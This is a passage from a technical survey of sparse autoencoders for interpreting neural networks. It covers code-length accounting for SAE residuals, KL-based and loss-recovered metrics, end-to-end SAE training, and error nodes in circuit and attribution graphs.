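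An SAE's encoder produces one set of coefficients for each activation. The researcher regards this as a convention, because a different encoder for the same dictionary could produce another set. Choosing the set with the shortest description is less arbitrary. If f₁ has a coefficient near 1 on half of the tokens where it is active, sending that value takes 1 bit. If it has a coefficient near 4 on one such token in 64, sending that value takes 6 bits. The reading with the coefficient near 1 is then shorter, as long as the other coefficients take about the same number of bits. This method selects one reading, but it doesn't show that the network itself treats the activation as f₁ plus f₂.

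Two SAEs with the same scores can also lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this for linear readouts, which predict a property such as the text's language from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The proof takes two readouts and constructs two reconstructions with the same squared error and L0, each of which preserves a different readout better.

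Deshpande also trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small's activations after the eighth block. He trained one SAE in each pair to minimize squared error alone, and the other to also keep the predictions of refitted readouts close to those from the original activations. In three pairs, the second SAE distorted the readouts 10.6 to 11.4 percent less on average, with almost the same squared error and an L0 of about 31 in both. Each SAE still preserved some readouts better than the other did.

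Counting bits doesn't automatically solve this problem. Description length can be used to choose between two codes for the same reconstruction, but if the residual's code length depends only on total squared error, it will be nearly the same for Deshpande's paired SAEs. A researcher who cares about particular readouts would need a stricter tolerance for errors that affect those readouts.

### Checking the GPT-2 comparison

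The most striking numbers from Ayonrinde and colleagues concern GPT-2 small. They used an existing SAE for layer 8, with about 25,000 directions and an L0 of 65, and allowed 7 bits for each coefficient. An upper bound on the code length is L0 × (B + log₂ D), where B is the number of bits per coefficient and D is now the number of directions. They compared this with two alternatives:

| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
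|---|---|---|
| The SAE | 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) | 1,405 |
| The activations sent directly | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| A direction for every possible activation | 7 × 128 × log₂ 50,257 | 13,993 |

The SAE seems to save 3,971 bits per token, or 74 percent, compared with sending the activations. But it explains only 93 percent of the variance, while the other two codes are supposed to lose nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this but still conclude from the numbers that a reasonable SAE compresses the activations.

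#### The one-hot figure

The last row of the table is a "one-hot" code, in which exactly one direction is active on each token. The SAE was for sequences of 128 tokens, and GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so identifying a sequence takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The published figure is 13,993. When a reader who had calculated 1,999 asked about the difference, one of the researchers replied that they had also multiplied by the 7 bits in a coefficient.

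Their formula adds the bits for the coefficient to the bits for the direction, so that multiplication doesn't follow from it. With one active direction, the formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. The researcher granted that one could argue for the lower number but pointed out that it is still larger than 1,405.

A bigger problem with this row is that the dictionary only needs a direction for each activation in the dataset, not for every possible sequence. According to *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the page that accompanies the trained SAEs, training used 300 million tokens. Identifying one of 300 million directions takes about 28 bits. If the dictionary adds nothing to the total, this code is shorter than the SAE's by a factor of 50 and has no error.

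The length of the dictionary rules out giving each token its own direction. Each direction has 768 numbers, or 5,376 bits at 7 bits each, and the sender uses it only once, so the full message takes about 5,404 bits per token, slightly more than sending the activations directly. Treating the dictionary's length as fixed is correct for an SAE with 25,000 directions, but not for a dictionary that grows with the data.

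#### Adding the residual

The following recalculation, which is not from Ayonrinde and colleagues, assumes that the activations are Gaussian with equal variance in all 768 dimensions and that the SAE reduces the variance by the same factor in each. An FVU of 0.07 then saves 1.92 bits per dimension by the formula ½ log₂(1/FVU), or 1,473 bits per token. The SAE's codes take 1,405 bits per token, so the net saving is about 69 bits per token, compared with the apparent saving of 3,971.

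With a tolerance of 1 percent of the variance, for example, sending the activations directly takes 2,551 bits, and sending the SAE's codes and residual takes 2,483, less than 3 percent fewer. Almost all of the apparent saving came from comparing a message with a 7 percent error to one with hardly any error.

The net saving of 69 bits depends heavily on the exact variance explained. At 90 percent, the SAE would save 1,276 bits on the residual, and the total would be 129 bits longer than sending the activations directly. The two methods break even at about 92.1 percent. Using the SAE's unrounded scores, 92.57 percent of the variance and an L0 of 65.47, reduces the net saving to about 25 bits.

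The sender also has to transmit the dictionary. It has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, or 19.2 million numbers, which take 134 million bits at 7 bits each. At a saving of 69 bits per token, it takes about 2 million tokens to save that many bits. At the apparent saving of 3,971 bits per token, it would have taken only 34,000. Over the 300 million training tokens, the dictionary adds less than half a bit per token, so leaving it out is reasonable for a dataset of that size. On a sample of 500,000 tokens, it would add 269 bits per token, which is more than the 69 bits saved.

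### What could change the result

The published code for the SAE is longer than necessary because it sends a separate number for each active direction, which also conveys an order that the receiver doesn't need. Sending the directions as an unordered combination, as Ramírez and Sapiro do, reduces the bits for identifying them from 950 to 662. The codes then take 1,117 bits in total. The next table shows the net saving per token with each code, under the same Gaussian assumption and without counting the dictionary.

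| Variance explained | Saved on the residual | Net saving, published code | Net saving, combination code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,660 | 255 | 543 |
| 93% | 1,473 | 69 | 356 |
| 90% | 1,276 | −129 | 159 |
| 85% | 1,051 | −354 | −66 |

With the combination code, the SAE is still worthwhile at 90 percent but not at 85 percent. At 93 percent, after about 380,000 tokens, the SAE has saved as many bits as it takes to describe the dictionary.

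Entropy coding could shorten the message further, because some directions are active much more often than others. If 250 common directions accounted for half of the active directions on an average token, identifying that token's active directions would take about 500 bits. The coefficients might also need fewer than 7 bits each. Using 5 bits, as in the MNIST study, would shorten the message by another 130 bits per token, though the coarser rounding would add some error.

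Other changes favour sending the activations without an SAE. The figure of 1,473 bits assumes equal variances. When the variances are unequal, a sender can save bits by rotating the activations with principal component analysis (PCA) and applying reverse water-filling. PCA uses 768 directions, so its dictionary is about a thirtieth as long as the SAE's.

Suppose the sender may leave the same total error as the SAE, 7 percent of the variance. If half of the components vary four times as much as the other half, the PCA code takes 1,350 bits, which is shorter than the SAE's published code but longer than the combination code. If 100 components contain 90 percent of the variance, the PCA code takes only about 570 bits, much less than either version of the SAE's code.

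If the receiver needs a smaller error, the sender must also correct the SAE's residual, which changes the comparison again. If the SAE reduces the variance of every component by the same factor, it saves 1,473 bits however unequal the components are. If it leaves the same error in every component, it saves only 1,350 bits in the first case and 570 in the second. To settle the comparison, a researcher would need the variances of the activations and the residual for each component.

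The activations also may not be Gaussian, and a code that learns their distribution can be shorter. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) studies this for GPT-2 small when one device runs the first layers and sends the activations to another. It compares several learned entropy models, which estimate how likely each value is. When the activations were sent after the sixth block, two of the models needed more bits than a third for the same quality of next-token prediction. The paper attributes this to more complex entropy models generalizing less well. An SAE might therefore give a shorter description than one direct code but a longer one than a better direct code.

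### Later work and the missing terms

Some recent work still reports code lengths without a residual. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) uses an SAE with 4,096 directions to compress the internal vectors that one AI model sends to another. With 4 active directions for each of 1,026 vectors, and 2 bytes each for the index and the coefficient, the message takes 16 KB instead of 2,052 KB. That is 128 times smaller, but according to the paper, the ratio depends partly on the original 32-bit format, not just on sparse coding.

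A Gaussian code is a more demanding comparison. The sparse message uses 128 bits per vector, and the size of the original implies 512 numbers per vector, which works out to a quarter of a bit per number. At that rate, a Gaussian code for numbers of equal variance would leave about 71 percent of the variance unexplained, so the SAE has to explain more than 29 percent to do better. That target is far easier to check than a ratio against 32-bit numbers. Omitting the residual is reasonable if the second model never needs it, which is why the study measures performance on nine benchmarks.

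*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes all three parts of the description length in its training objective. The squared error stands for the bits in the residual, a penalty on the coefficients stands for the bits in the codes, and a further penalty applies to each direction that any example uses, which makes the method less likely to add a direction for only a few examples. The three terms are penalties with chosen weights, so the objective has the form of a description length but does not count bits under a stated code.

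Fel and colleagues do include the residual, in bits, in their total. They trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3's activations, each with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, of which 8 to 64 were active at a time. At a tolerance of 20 percent of the variance, dictionaries with several directions per block gave shorter descriptions than ordinary SAEs at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested.

Much of the advantage comes from using fewer bits to identify the active directions. Choosing 16 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If each block has three directions, this activates 48 directions out of 12,288. An ordinary SAE with the same L0 of 48 would need about 449 bits to choose those directions individually.

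Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions each block used, giving less weight to dimensions that accounted for little of the block's variation. The average levelled off near three, even when they allowed up to 16 directions per block. This gives some support to the two to four directions that produced the shortest descriptions, because the measurement doesn't use description length and so doesn't depend on how many bits they assigned to the residual.

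## What the residual does inside language models

The Gaussian codes in the earlier calculations assign bits to a residual by its variance, but a model's later layers may depend on some missing directions far more than others. To test how well variance predicts lost behaviour, researchers replace a language model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measure how the model's predictions change.

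### Random errors of the same size

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors harm a model's predictions more than other errors of the same length. He used SAEs with about 25,000 directions for GPT-2 small's residual stream, and two million tokens of text. For each activation, he measured the distance to the SAE's reconstruction and chose a random point at the same distance from the activation. He then ran the rest of the network from the reconstruction and from the random point, and measured the KL divergence of each result from the original predictions.

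The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. The ratio stayed above two when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, so a build-up of errors across tokens didn't explain it. The tendency of SAEs to return vectors that are too short didn't explain it either. For SAEs on the outputs of attention sublayers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the errors pathological and warned that lowering the reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful.

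In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reproduced the gap but argued that the random points were a poor comparison. Activations vary more in some directions than others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones that matter. They instead took the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved the original activation the same distance in that direction. The resulting KL was generally close to that of the SAE errors and nearly equal at layer 6, though the match varied by layer.

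A related experiment in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the effect on the network grew fastest. On average, this was step 41.1 for a real target activation, 41.5 for the SAE's reconstruction of it, and 52.5 for a random target.

SAE errors therefore seem about as harmful as other errors in directions where activations normally vary. Gurnee's ratios still matter for description length. Both kinds of error in his test had the same squared length, so errors that add equally to the FVU can differ more than fourfold in KL.

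A standard approximation for small errors shows why. If e is the residual, the KL in nats is roughly

½ eᵀFe,

where F (the Fisher information matrix) measures how strongly the output probabilities react to a change in each direction. Suppose F is 0.2 for one direction and 0.002 for another. A residual of length 1 along the first causes a KL of about 0.1 nats, and the same residual along the second causes 0.001. The FVU gives both directions the same weight. The approximation breaks down for larger errors: Lee and Heimersheim saw the KL stay almost flat at first and then rise roughly in proportion to the error's length.

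### Loss recovered

Many papers report the effect of a residual as a percentage called loss recovered. Researchers measure the model's loss with the original activations, with the SAE's reconstructions, and with the activations set to zero (zero ablation). The score is

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original).

Suppose that the loss is 3.0 nats per token originally, 3.2 with the SAE and 12.0 with zero ablation. The score is then 8.8/9.0, or 97.8 percent, even though the SAE adds 0.2 nats (0.29 bits) per token. A text of 1,000 tokens would therefore take about 290 more bits to encode.

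The score is so high because zero ablation ruins the model. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so a model with a loss of 12.0 does worse than chance. The next table uses the same SAE, which still loses 0.2 nats, and changes only the baseline.

| Loss with the baseline | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 12.0 | 97.8% |
| 5.0 | 90.0% |
| 3.5 | 60.0% |

The choice of baseline doesn't change how two SAEs at the same layer rank. Scores from different layers or models aren't comparable, because zero ablation damages some more than others.

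### The compute equivalent of a lost nat

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million directions on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. The loss recovered was 98.2 percent. They considered this figure hard to interpret, so they compared GPT-4 with the SAE inserted to smaller language models. Its loss was about the same as that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* repeats the estimate and adds that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

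The two figures for this SAE differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in training compute. A commenter made a similar conversion for SAEs that raised GPT-2 small's loss by up to 0.3 nats. In Pythia, a family of open research models, 0.3 nats is roughly the gap between the versions with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The compute equivalent is easier to understand than a percentage, but calculating it requires comparable models trained with different amounts of compute.

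Later work suggests that some of this kind of loss comes from how researchers train SAEs rather than from the dictionary's size. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) added a short final training stage that also penalized errors in the model's outputs, which cut the rise in loss by 20 to 50 percent in smaller models. It is unclear from this result how much the same step would have helped GPT-4's SAE.

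A larger dictionary might not remove the remaining error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the unexplained variance as a function of dictionary size and the number of active directions. The formula fitted much better when it included a term that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. With 32 active directions, that term is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × ln 32), or about 0.20. If the formula held for dictionaries of any size, about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, or structure that SAEs handle badly.

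### Rare large errors

Loss recovered and mean KL are both averages over tokens. Consider two SAEs:

- The first causes a KL of 0.06 bits on every token.
- The second causes 0.01 bits on 99 percent of tokens and 5 bits on the remaining 1 percent, which also averages 0.06.

A KL of 5 bits is a serious failure. It occurs, for example, when the original network is certain of the next token and the replacement gives that token a probability of 1 in 32. The two SAEs are equally good for the length of a long message, which depends only on the sum of the KL over all tokens. But the second is excellent on most tokens and useless on a few, which matters to someone trying to explain one particular answer.

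SAE errors seem to follow the second pattern to some extent. For individual tokens, Gurnee compared the SAE's reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance. Many reconstructions did about as well as a typical random point, but many did far worse. Tokens with a large gap at one layer also tended to have one at other layers, though he found no obvious pattern in which tokens had large gaps. Gurnee also reported the KL at the 99.9th percentile, which would be 0.06 bits for the first SAE above and 5 bits for the second.

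### Dark matter

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the variance that remains unexplained as dictionaries grow. They used existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

One regression predicted the squared length of the SAE's error from the original activation. It explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in most cases, which the researchers summarize as over 90 percent. Another predicted the error vector itself and explained between 15 and 72 percent, which they summarize as about half. They had expected less, since an ideal SAE would leave only noise.

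The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the original activations, so a regression could have predicted some of the error just by restoring the missing length. If it were doing only that, its predictions would point in nearly the same direction as the activations, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5, so the regression was predicting something else. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs largely fail to learn certain linear subspaces, meaning whole groups of directions.

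They call the rest of the error nonlinear. In the middle layers, it accounted for a roughly constant share of the variance at a given L0, even as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. Larger SAEs also had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. These results suggest that adding directions mainly reduces the linear part, although the researchers had to extrapolate beyond the largest SAEs available.

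To find out whether the two parts differ in kind, they trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs left 54 percent of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59 percent in the nonlinear part, a modest difference. When they added either part back to the reconstruction and ran the model, the rise in loss shrank roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise. Variance was a reasonable guide to lost behaviour in this test, unlike in Gurnee's. Both parts came from real SAE errors, whereas Gurnee's random errors mostly pointed in directions where activations hardly vary.

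Later research on the directions that SAEs do learn gives some support to the idea that part of the activations is unsuited to sparse description. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied directions active on more than 10 percent of tokens. When they removed the subspace these directions span from Gemma 2's activations and trained a new SAE on the result, it learned almost no dense directions. The dense directions therefore reflect something in the activations rather than an accident of training. Some, for instance, track a token's position in a sentence, which the model needs all the time.

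Others lie in a part of the activation space that contributes much of an activation's length but has little direct effect on which token comes next. Removing one of these directions changed how spread out the model's predictions were, but the effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the model's normalization step fixed. An SAE that missed such a direction could have a high FVU and still barely change the model's preferred next token, though it might change the model's confidence.

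### What a predictable error saves

The dark-matter result doesn't justify deducting half of the residual's variance, because Engels and colleagues predicted the error from the original activation, which the receiver doesn't have. Suppose a dictionary always drops the third entry of an activation h. The error is then an exact linear function of h, but if h = (3, 4, 1), a receiver with only (3, 4, 0) can't work out the missing 1.

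Engels and colleagues also tried predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs for earlier parts of Gemma 2's 9-billion-parameter model. The receiver could already have these outputs, which predicted 6 to 10 percent of the variance in the error at layer 20. Predicting 10 percent saves ½ log₂(1/0.9), or 0.076 bits per dimension, which is about 270 bits per token for activations with 3,584 entries. Sending the regression's 12.8 million numbers at 8 bits each takes as many bits as the prediction saves over about 380,000 tokens.

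Variation in the size of errors can also be used to shorten the code. Suppose that the residual variance per dimension is 0.02 on half of the tokens and 0.18 on the other half, with a tolerance of 0.01. A code designed for the average variance of 0.10 takes 1.66 bits per dimension. If the sender first uses one bit to say which kind of token it is, codes designed for the two kinds take 0.50 and 2.08 bits per dimension, or 1.29 on average. For activations with 768 entries, that saves about 280 bits per token. Treating the residual as noise with a single variance therefore overestimates its description length.

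### Training an SAE on the model's outputs

If equal squared errors can have unequal effects, a researcher can train SAEs to reduce the effects directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this for GPT-2 small. They compared three objectives, each with the usual sparsity penalty:

- A local SAE minimizes the squared error in the activations it reconstructs.
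- An end-to-end SAE minimizes the KL between the original predictions and the predictions with the SAE inserted.
- A third version minimizes the KL plus the squared error in the activations of all later layers.

The researchers kept the language model's weights fixed, so only the SAE could change. The next table lists three SAEs for layer 6 with similar effects on the loss.

| Objective | L0 | Directions in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
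|---|---|---|---|
| Local squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output KL and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed less than half as many active directions as the local one to reach the same loss. At equal L0, the loss increase from both new versions was less than 45 percent of the increase from local SAEs. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but doubling the local SAEs' training data didn't noticeably improve them. Braun and colleagues conclude that local SAEs use capacity on patterns in the data that matter little to the network's predictions.

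After an end-to-end SAE, the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than after a local one, even though the final predictions were about as good. The network may therefore compute similar predictions in a different way, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the original computation. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different directions. Adding the later activations to the training objective brought the errors at later layers close to those of local SAEs and made the directions similar across starting points again.

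Lee and Heimersheim found that the errors of end-to-end SAEs lie in directions to which GPT-2 is unusually insensitive. When they moved activations along these errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose steeply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The directions that end-to-end SAEs learned did not affect the outputs more strongly than those of local SAEs, though Lee and Heimersheim had expected them to.

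Which SAE gives the shorter total description depends on what the receiver needs. With 8 bits per coefficient and the combination code of Ramírez and Sapiro, the codes take about 1,240 bits per token for the local SAE in the table and about 520 for the end-to-end SAE. If only the network's outputs matter, the end-to-end SAE does equally well with about 720 fewer bits per token. If the receiver needs the original activations, the sender must also encode the residual, which is larger for the end-to-end SAE. Under the equal-variance Gaussian assumption, the saving disappears once the end-to-end SAE's FVU is about 3.7 times the local SAE's.

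Adding the bits for the codes to the KL would give an absurd ranking. In the example of loss recovered, zero ablation needs no codes and raises the loss by 9 nats, or 13 bits, per token, so its total would be far below 520 bits. If the sender transmits the codes and only the outputs matter, the researcher therefore also needs a limit on the output error.

### Mixing KL with squared error

Karvonen's method keeps most of the training cheap. He trains an SAE on squared error as usual and switches to a mixed objective for the last 25 million tokens:

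loss = ½ × (squared error + α × KL).

He resets α for every batch so that the two terms are equally large. Without this, their sizes can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer. On the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the short final stage matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 and 160 active directions. With 20, it did worse but was still improving.

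Karvonen also tried the final stage with KL alone. The loss on new text was almost the same as with the mixture, but the squared error was much worse. Many different activations can produce similar predictions, so the reconstruction can drift from the original activation unless the training loss also includes squared error.

Other remedies, such as a small extra network after the SAE, achieved about 60 percent of the final stage's reduction in loss. They added little when he combined them with that stage, so they probably all correct the same error. He got more than half of the improvement from a rank-2 adapter, a correction to the SAE's weights built from two pairs of vectors per matrix. For an SAE with 65,536 directions of 2,304 numbers each, adapters for the encoder and decoder contain about 270,000 numbers, less than a thousandth of the SAE's 302 million. The sender can therefore correct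 this part of the loss with a very short description, transmitted only once.

Better predictions didn't reliably make SAEs more useful on SAEBench. After the final stage, SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty got better at isolating known concepts in single directions but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, and some of their scores moved in the opposite direction. SAEs that Karvonen trained end to end from the start scored lower than the others on several tests, despite a similar loss. He suggests that SAEs may score higher on these tests for representing tidy concepts than for representing what the network uses. That would be hard to rule out without knowing what the network uses.

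### Variance explained in newer SAEs

More recent measurements also show that variance explained doesn't reliably track how well an SAE preserves a model's behaviour. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained, averaged over layers, but generally reduced the rise in loss. SAEs on attention outputs preserved the model's performance less well than those at other sites, although the variance explained was substantial at every site.

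The sparser SAE would probably give the shorter code for the activations here. With a dictionary of 16,384 directions and 8 bits per coefficient, going from 80 to 160 active directions adds about 1,200 bits per token. Qwen3-1.7B's activations have 2,048 entries, so under the Gaussian assumption the FVU would have to fall by more than half to offset those bits. The small amount of extra variance that the denser SAE captures matters more to the model's predictions than its size suggests.

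Variance explained can also mislead in comparisons between models of different sizes. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an unreviewed research log, describes middle-layer SAEs that explained more of the variance in larger models at a fixed L0, but did more harm to the predictions when their reconstructions replaced the activations. It attributes the rise in variance explained to the larger variance of the bigger models' activations. If the squared error doubles while the variance quadruples, for example, the FVU halves. The log covers few settings and doesn't claim a general law, but the arithmetic applies to any comparison of FVUs across models.

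### Which information survives

Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs offer a different way to decide which errors matter. As described earlier, they keep the predictions of refitted linear readouts close to those from the original activations. To see what this changes, Deshpande works out the cost of leaving out a single direction in a simpler setting, where the only limit is on the number of dimensions a reconstruction may use. If the direction has variance v, leaving it out adds v to the squared error. Averaged over all readouts, it adds

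(v / (v + c))²,

where c is a constant that depends on how strongly the readouts penalize large weights. With c = 1, two directions with variances of 100 and 4 cost 100 and 4 in squared error, but 0.98 and 0.64 in readout error. A direction with 4 percent as much variance can therefore carry nearly two thirds as much readable information.

The two measures still rank the directions in the same order, so a reconstruction with limited dimensions would keep the same directions whichever is used. The order changes only if the researcher gives some readouts more weight. In a synthetic test, Deshpande gave extra weight to a family of readouts that depended on low-variance features. The median error on new readouts from that family fell by 25 percent, and the squared error didn't get worse.

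On GPT-2 small, he gave all readouts equal weight and then checked the effect on the network itself. On 2,048 passages of ordinary text, the new SAEs caused 1 to 3 percent less KL than their counterparts trained on squared error alone. But on prompts where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, the new SAEs were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate, in all three pairs.

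The extra readable information wasn't easier to find in individual directions, either. Deshpande compared one pair of SAEs for a Pythia model by trying to detect 60 families of concepts using at most five dictionary directions at a time. The decoder-preserving SAE did very slightly worse. One pair is too few to show a general disadvantage, but the result gives no sign that preserving readouts makes the dictionary easier to interpret.

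## Error nodes in circuit graphs

The measurements so far come from inserting one SAE at a time into a language model. Tracing how a model arrives at an answer requires dictionaries at many layers, and each leaves its own residual. Researchers usually add these residuals back to the circuit graph as error nodes, so the graph's exact match with the original network comes partly from terms that nobody has interpreted.

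### Sparse feature circuits

This use of error nodes began with *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. They treated both the features and the SAEs' errors as steps in the model's computation. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

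To find the nodes that matter for a task, Marks and colleagues used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They estimated how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if one node took its value from the other input, and kept the nodes with the largest effects. They scored the resulting circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

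Here m(M) is the full model's average preference for one verb form over the other. For m(C), the researchers fix every node outside the circuit at its average value, and for m(∅) they fix all the nodes. If m(M) is 5, m(C) is 4 and m(∅) is 1, the faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4.

Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. This comparison favours the features, because an error node counts as one node but contains 512 numbers, as many as the activation itself. Marks and colleagues acknowledged the problem and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing the MLP and attention errors did less damage, probably because each of those outputs is only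 one addition to the residual stream, which carries the results of all earlier layers.

The researchers interpreted one circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", and limited it to 86 nodes to keep the work manageable. Its faithfulness was only 0.21, even though some of those nodes were error nodes. Shi and colleagues point out that the interpretable part of these circuits depends on an uninterpretable remainder.

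### What the errors contribute

A preliminary online report, *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, describes similar experiments on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The model reads a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate" and must continue it with a verb that agrees with "girls". The researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their average values in all but the final two layers, which removed about 55,000 numbers specific to the sentence. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring the original values of about 25 features in layers 18 and 19, but not the errors, raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

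Much of the errors' effect on this task therefore seems to pass through features that the SAEs contain. The dictionaries for layers 18 and 19 had suitable features, but the model couldn't compute their values without the errors in earlier layers. The researchers suspect that those errors hold partly computed versions of features that the model builds over several layers. They also consider a simpler possibility, that the earlier SAEs fail to learn some ordinary features.

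A reader suggested a third explanation, that removing the errors might simply give later layers abnormal inputs, in which case the errors wouldn't need to contain anything meaningful. One of the researchers replied that swapping in the errors from another sentence pushes the model towards that sentence's verb form, so the errors must hold some information about the sentence. The reader agreed that this weakened the explanation but thought both effects could be present.

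The report also found that average faithfulness can be misleading. When the full model barely prefers the correct verb, the denominator is close to zero and faithfulness can become very large. If m(M) is 1.1, m(∅) is 1 and m(C) is 2, faithfulness is 10. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes averaged 0.833 over all the prompts, but only 0.526 over the third of them on which the model clearly preferred the correct verb. The circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

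### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* builds its graphs from cross-layer transcoders, whose features help predict MLP outputs in their own layer and later ones. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

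The full replacement model for the 18-layer model has no error nodes, and it gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so the match on ordinary text could be higher. Errors accumulate in the replacement model because each layer computes its features from activations that earlier errors have changed.

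To study one prompt, the researchers instead build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt and record three things:

- The transcoder's error at each layer and token, which they add back as a constant.
- The attention patterns, meaning how much information each token takes from each earlier token.
- The normalization denominators, which the network uses to rescale its activations.

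With these fixed, the input to each feature is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error nodes. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the same kind of graph for other models.

The local model would match the original exactly with any transcoder, so the 50 percent figure is much better evidence about the features. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the stricter kind of test to an image generator. It replaces all 32 of the generator's MLPs without error terms and compares the results with the original's on 512 prompts.

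The exact match also holds only while no activations are altered. An error node has no incoming edges, so its value stays fixed when a researcher alters an earlier feature. In the original network, the part of the MLP output that the node represents would usually change too. Anthropic's researchers altered activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers.

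### Replacement and completeness scores

*Circuit Tracing* uses two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on its error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them as follows:

- The replacement score is the share of paths from the input tokens to the output that pass only through features.
- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the output.

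The replacement and completeness scores both weight connections by their strength. Suppose an output gets 80 percent of its input from feature A and 20 percent from an error node. Feature A gets 70 percent of its own input from the prompt's tokens and 30 percent from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and A a weight of 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / 1.8, or about 0.76. Only the completeness score gives partial credit for a path that includes an error node.

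Long paths therefore lower the replacement score. For one prompt, *Circuit Tracing* reports the following scores for graphs from the 18-layer model:

| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so most of the gap in replacement scores probably comes from path length. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If each step keeps a share of influence equal to the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. These are close to the reported values, though the calculation mixes two prompts.

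Completeness and replacement scores do not always improve as reconstruction error falls. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* compares graphs from 300 conversations, and one SAE scored better than another on both measures despite a slightly higher normalized error (0.167 against 0.162).

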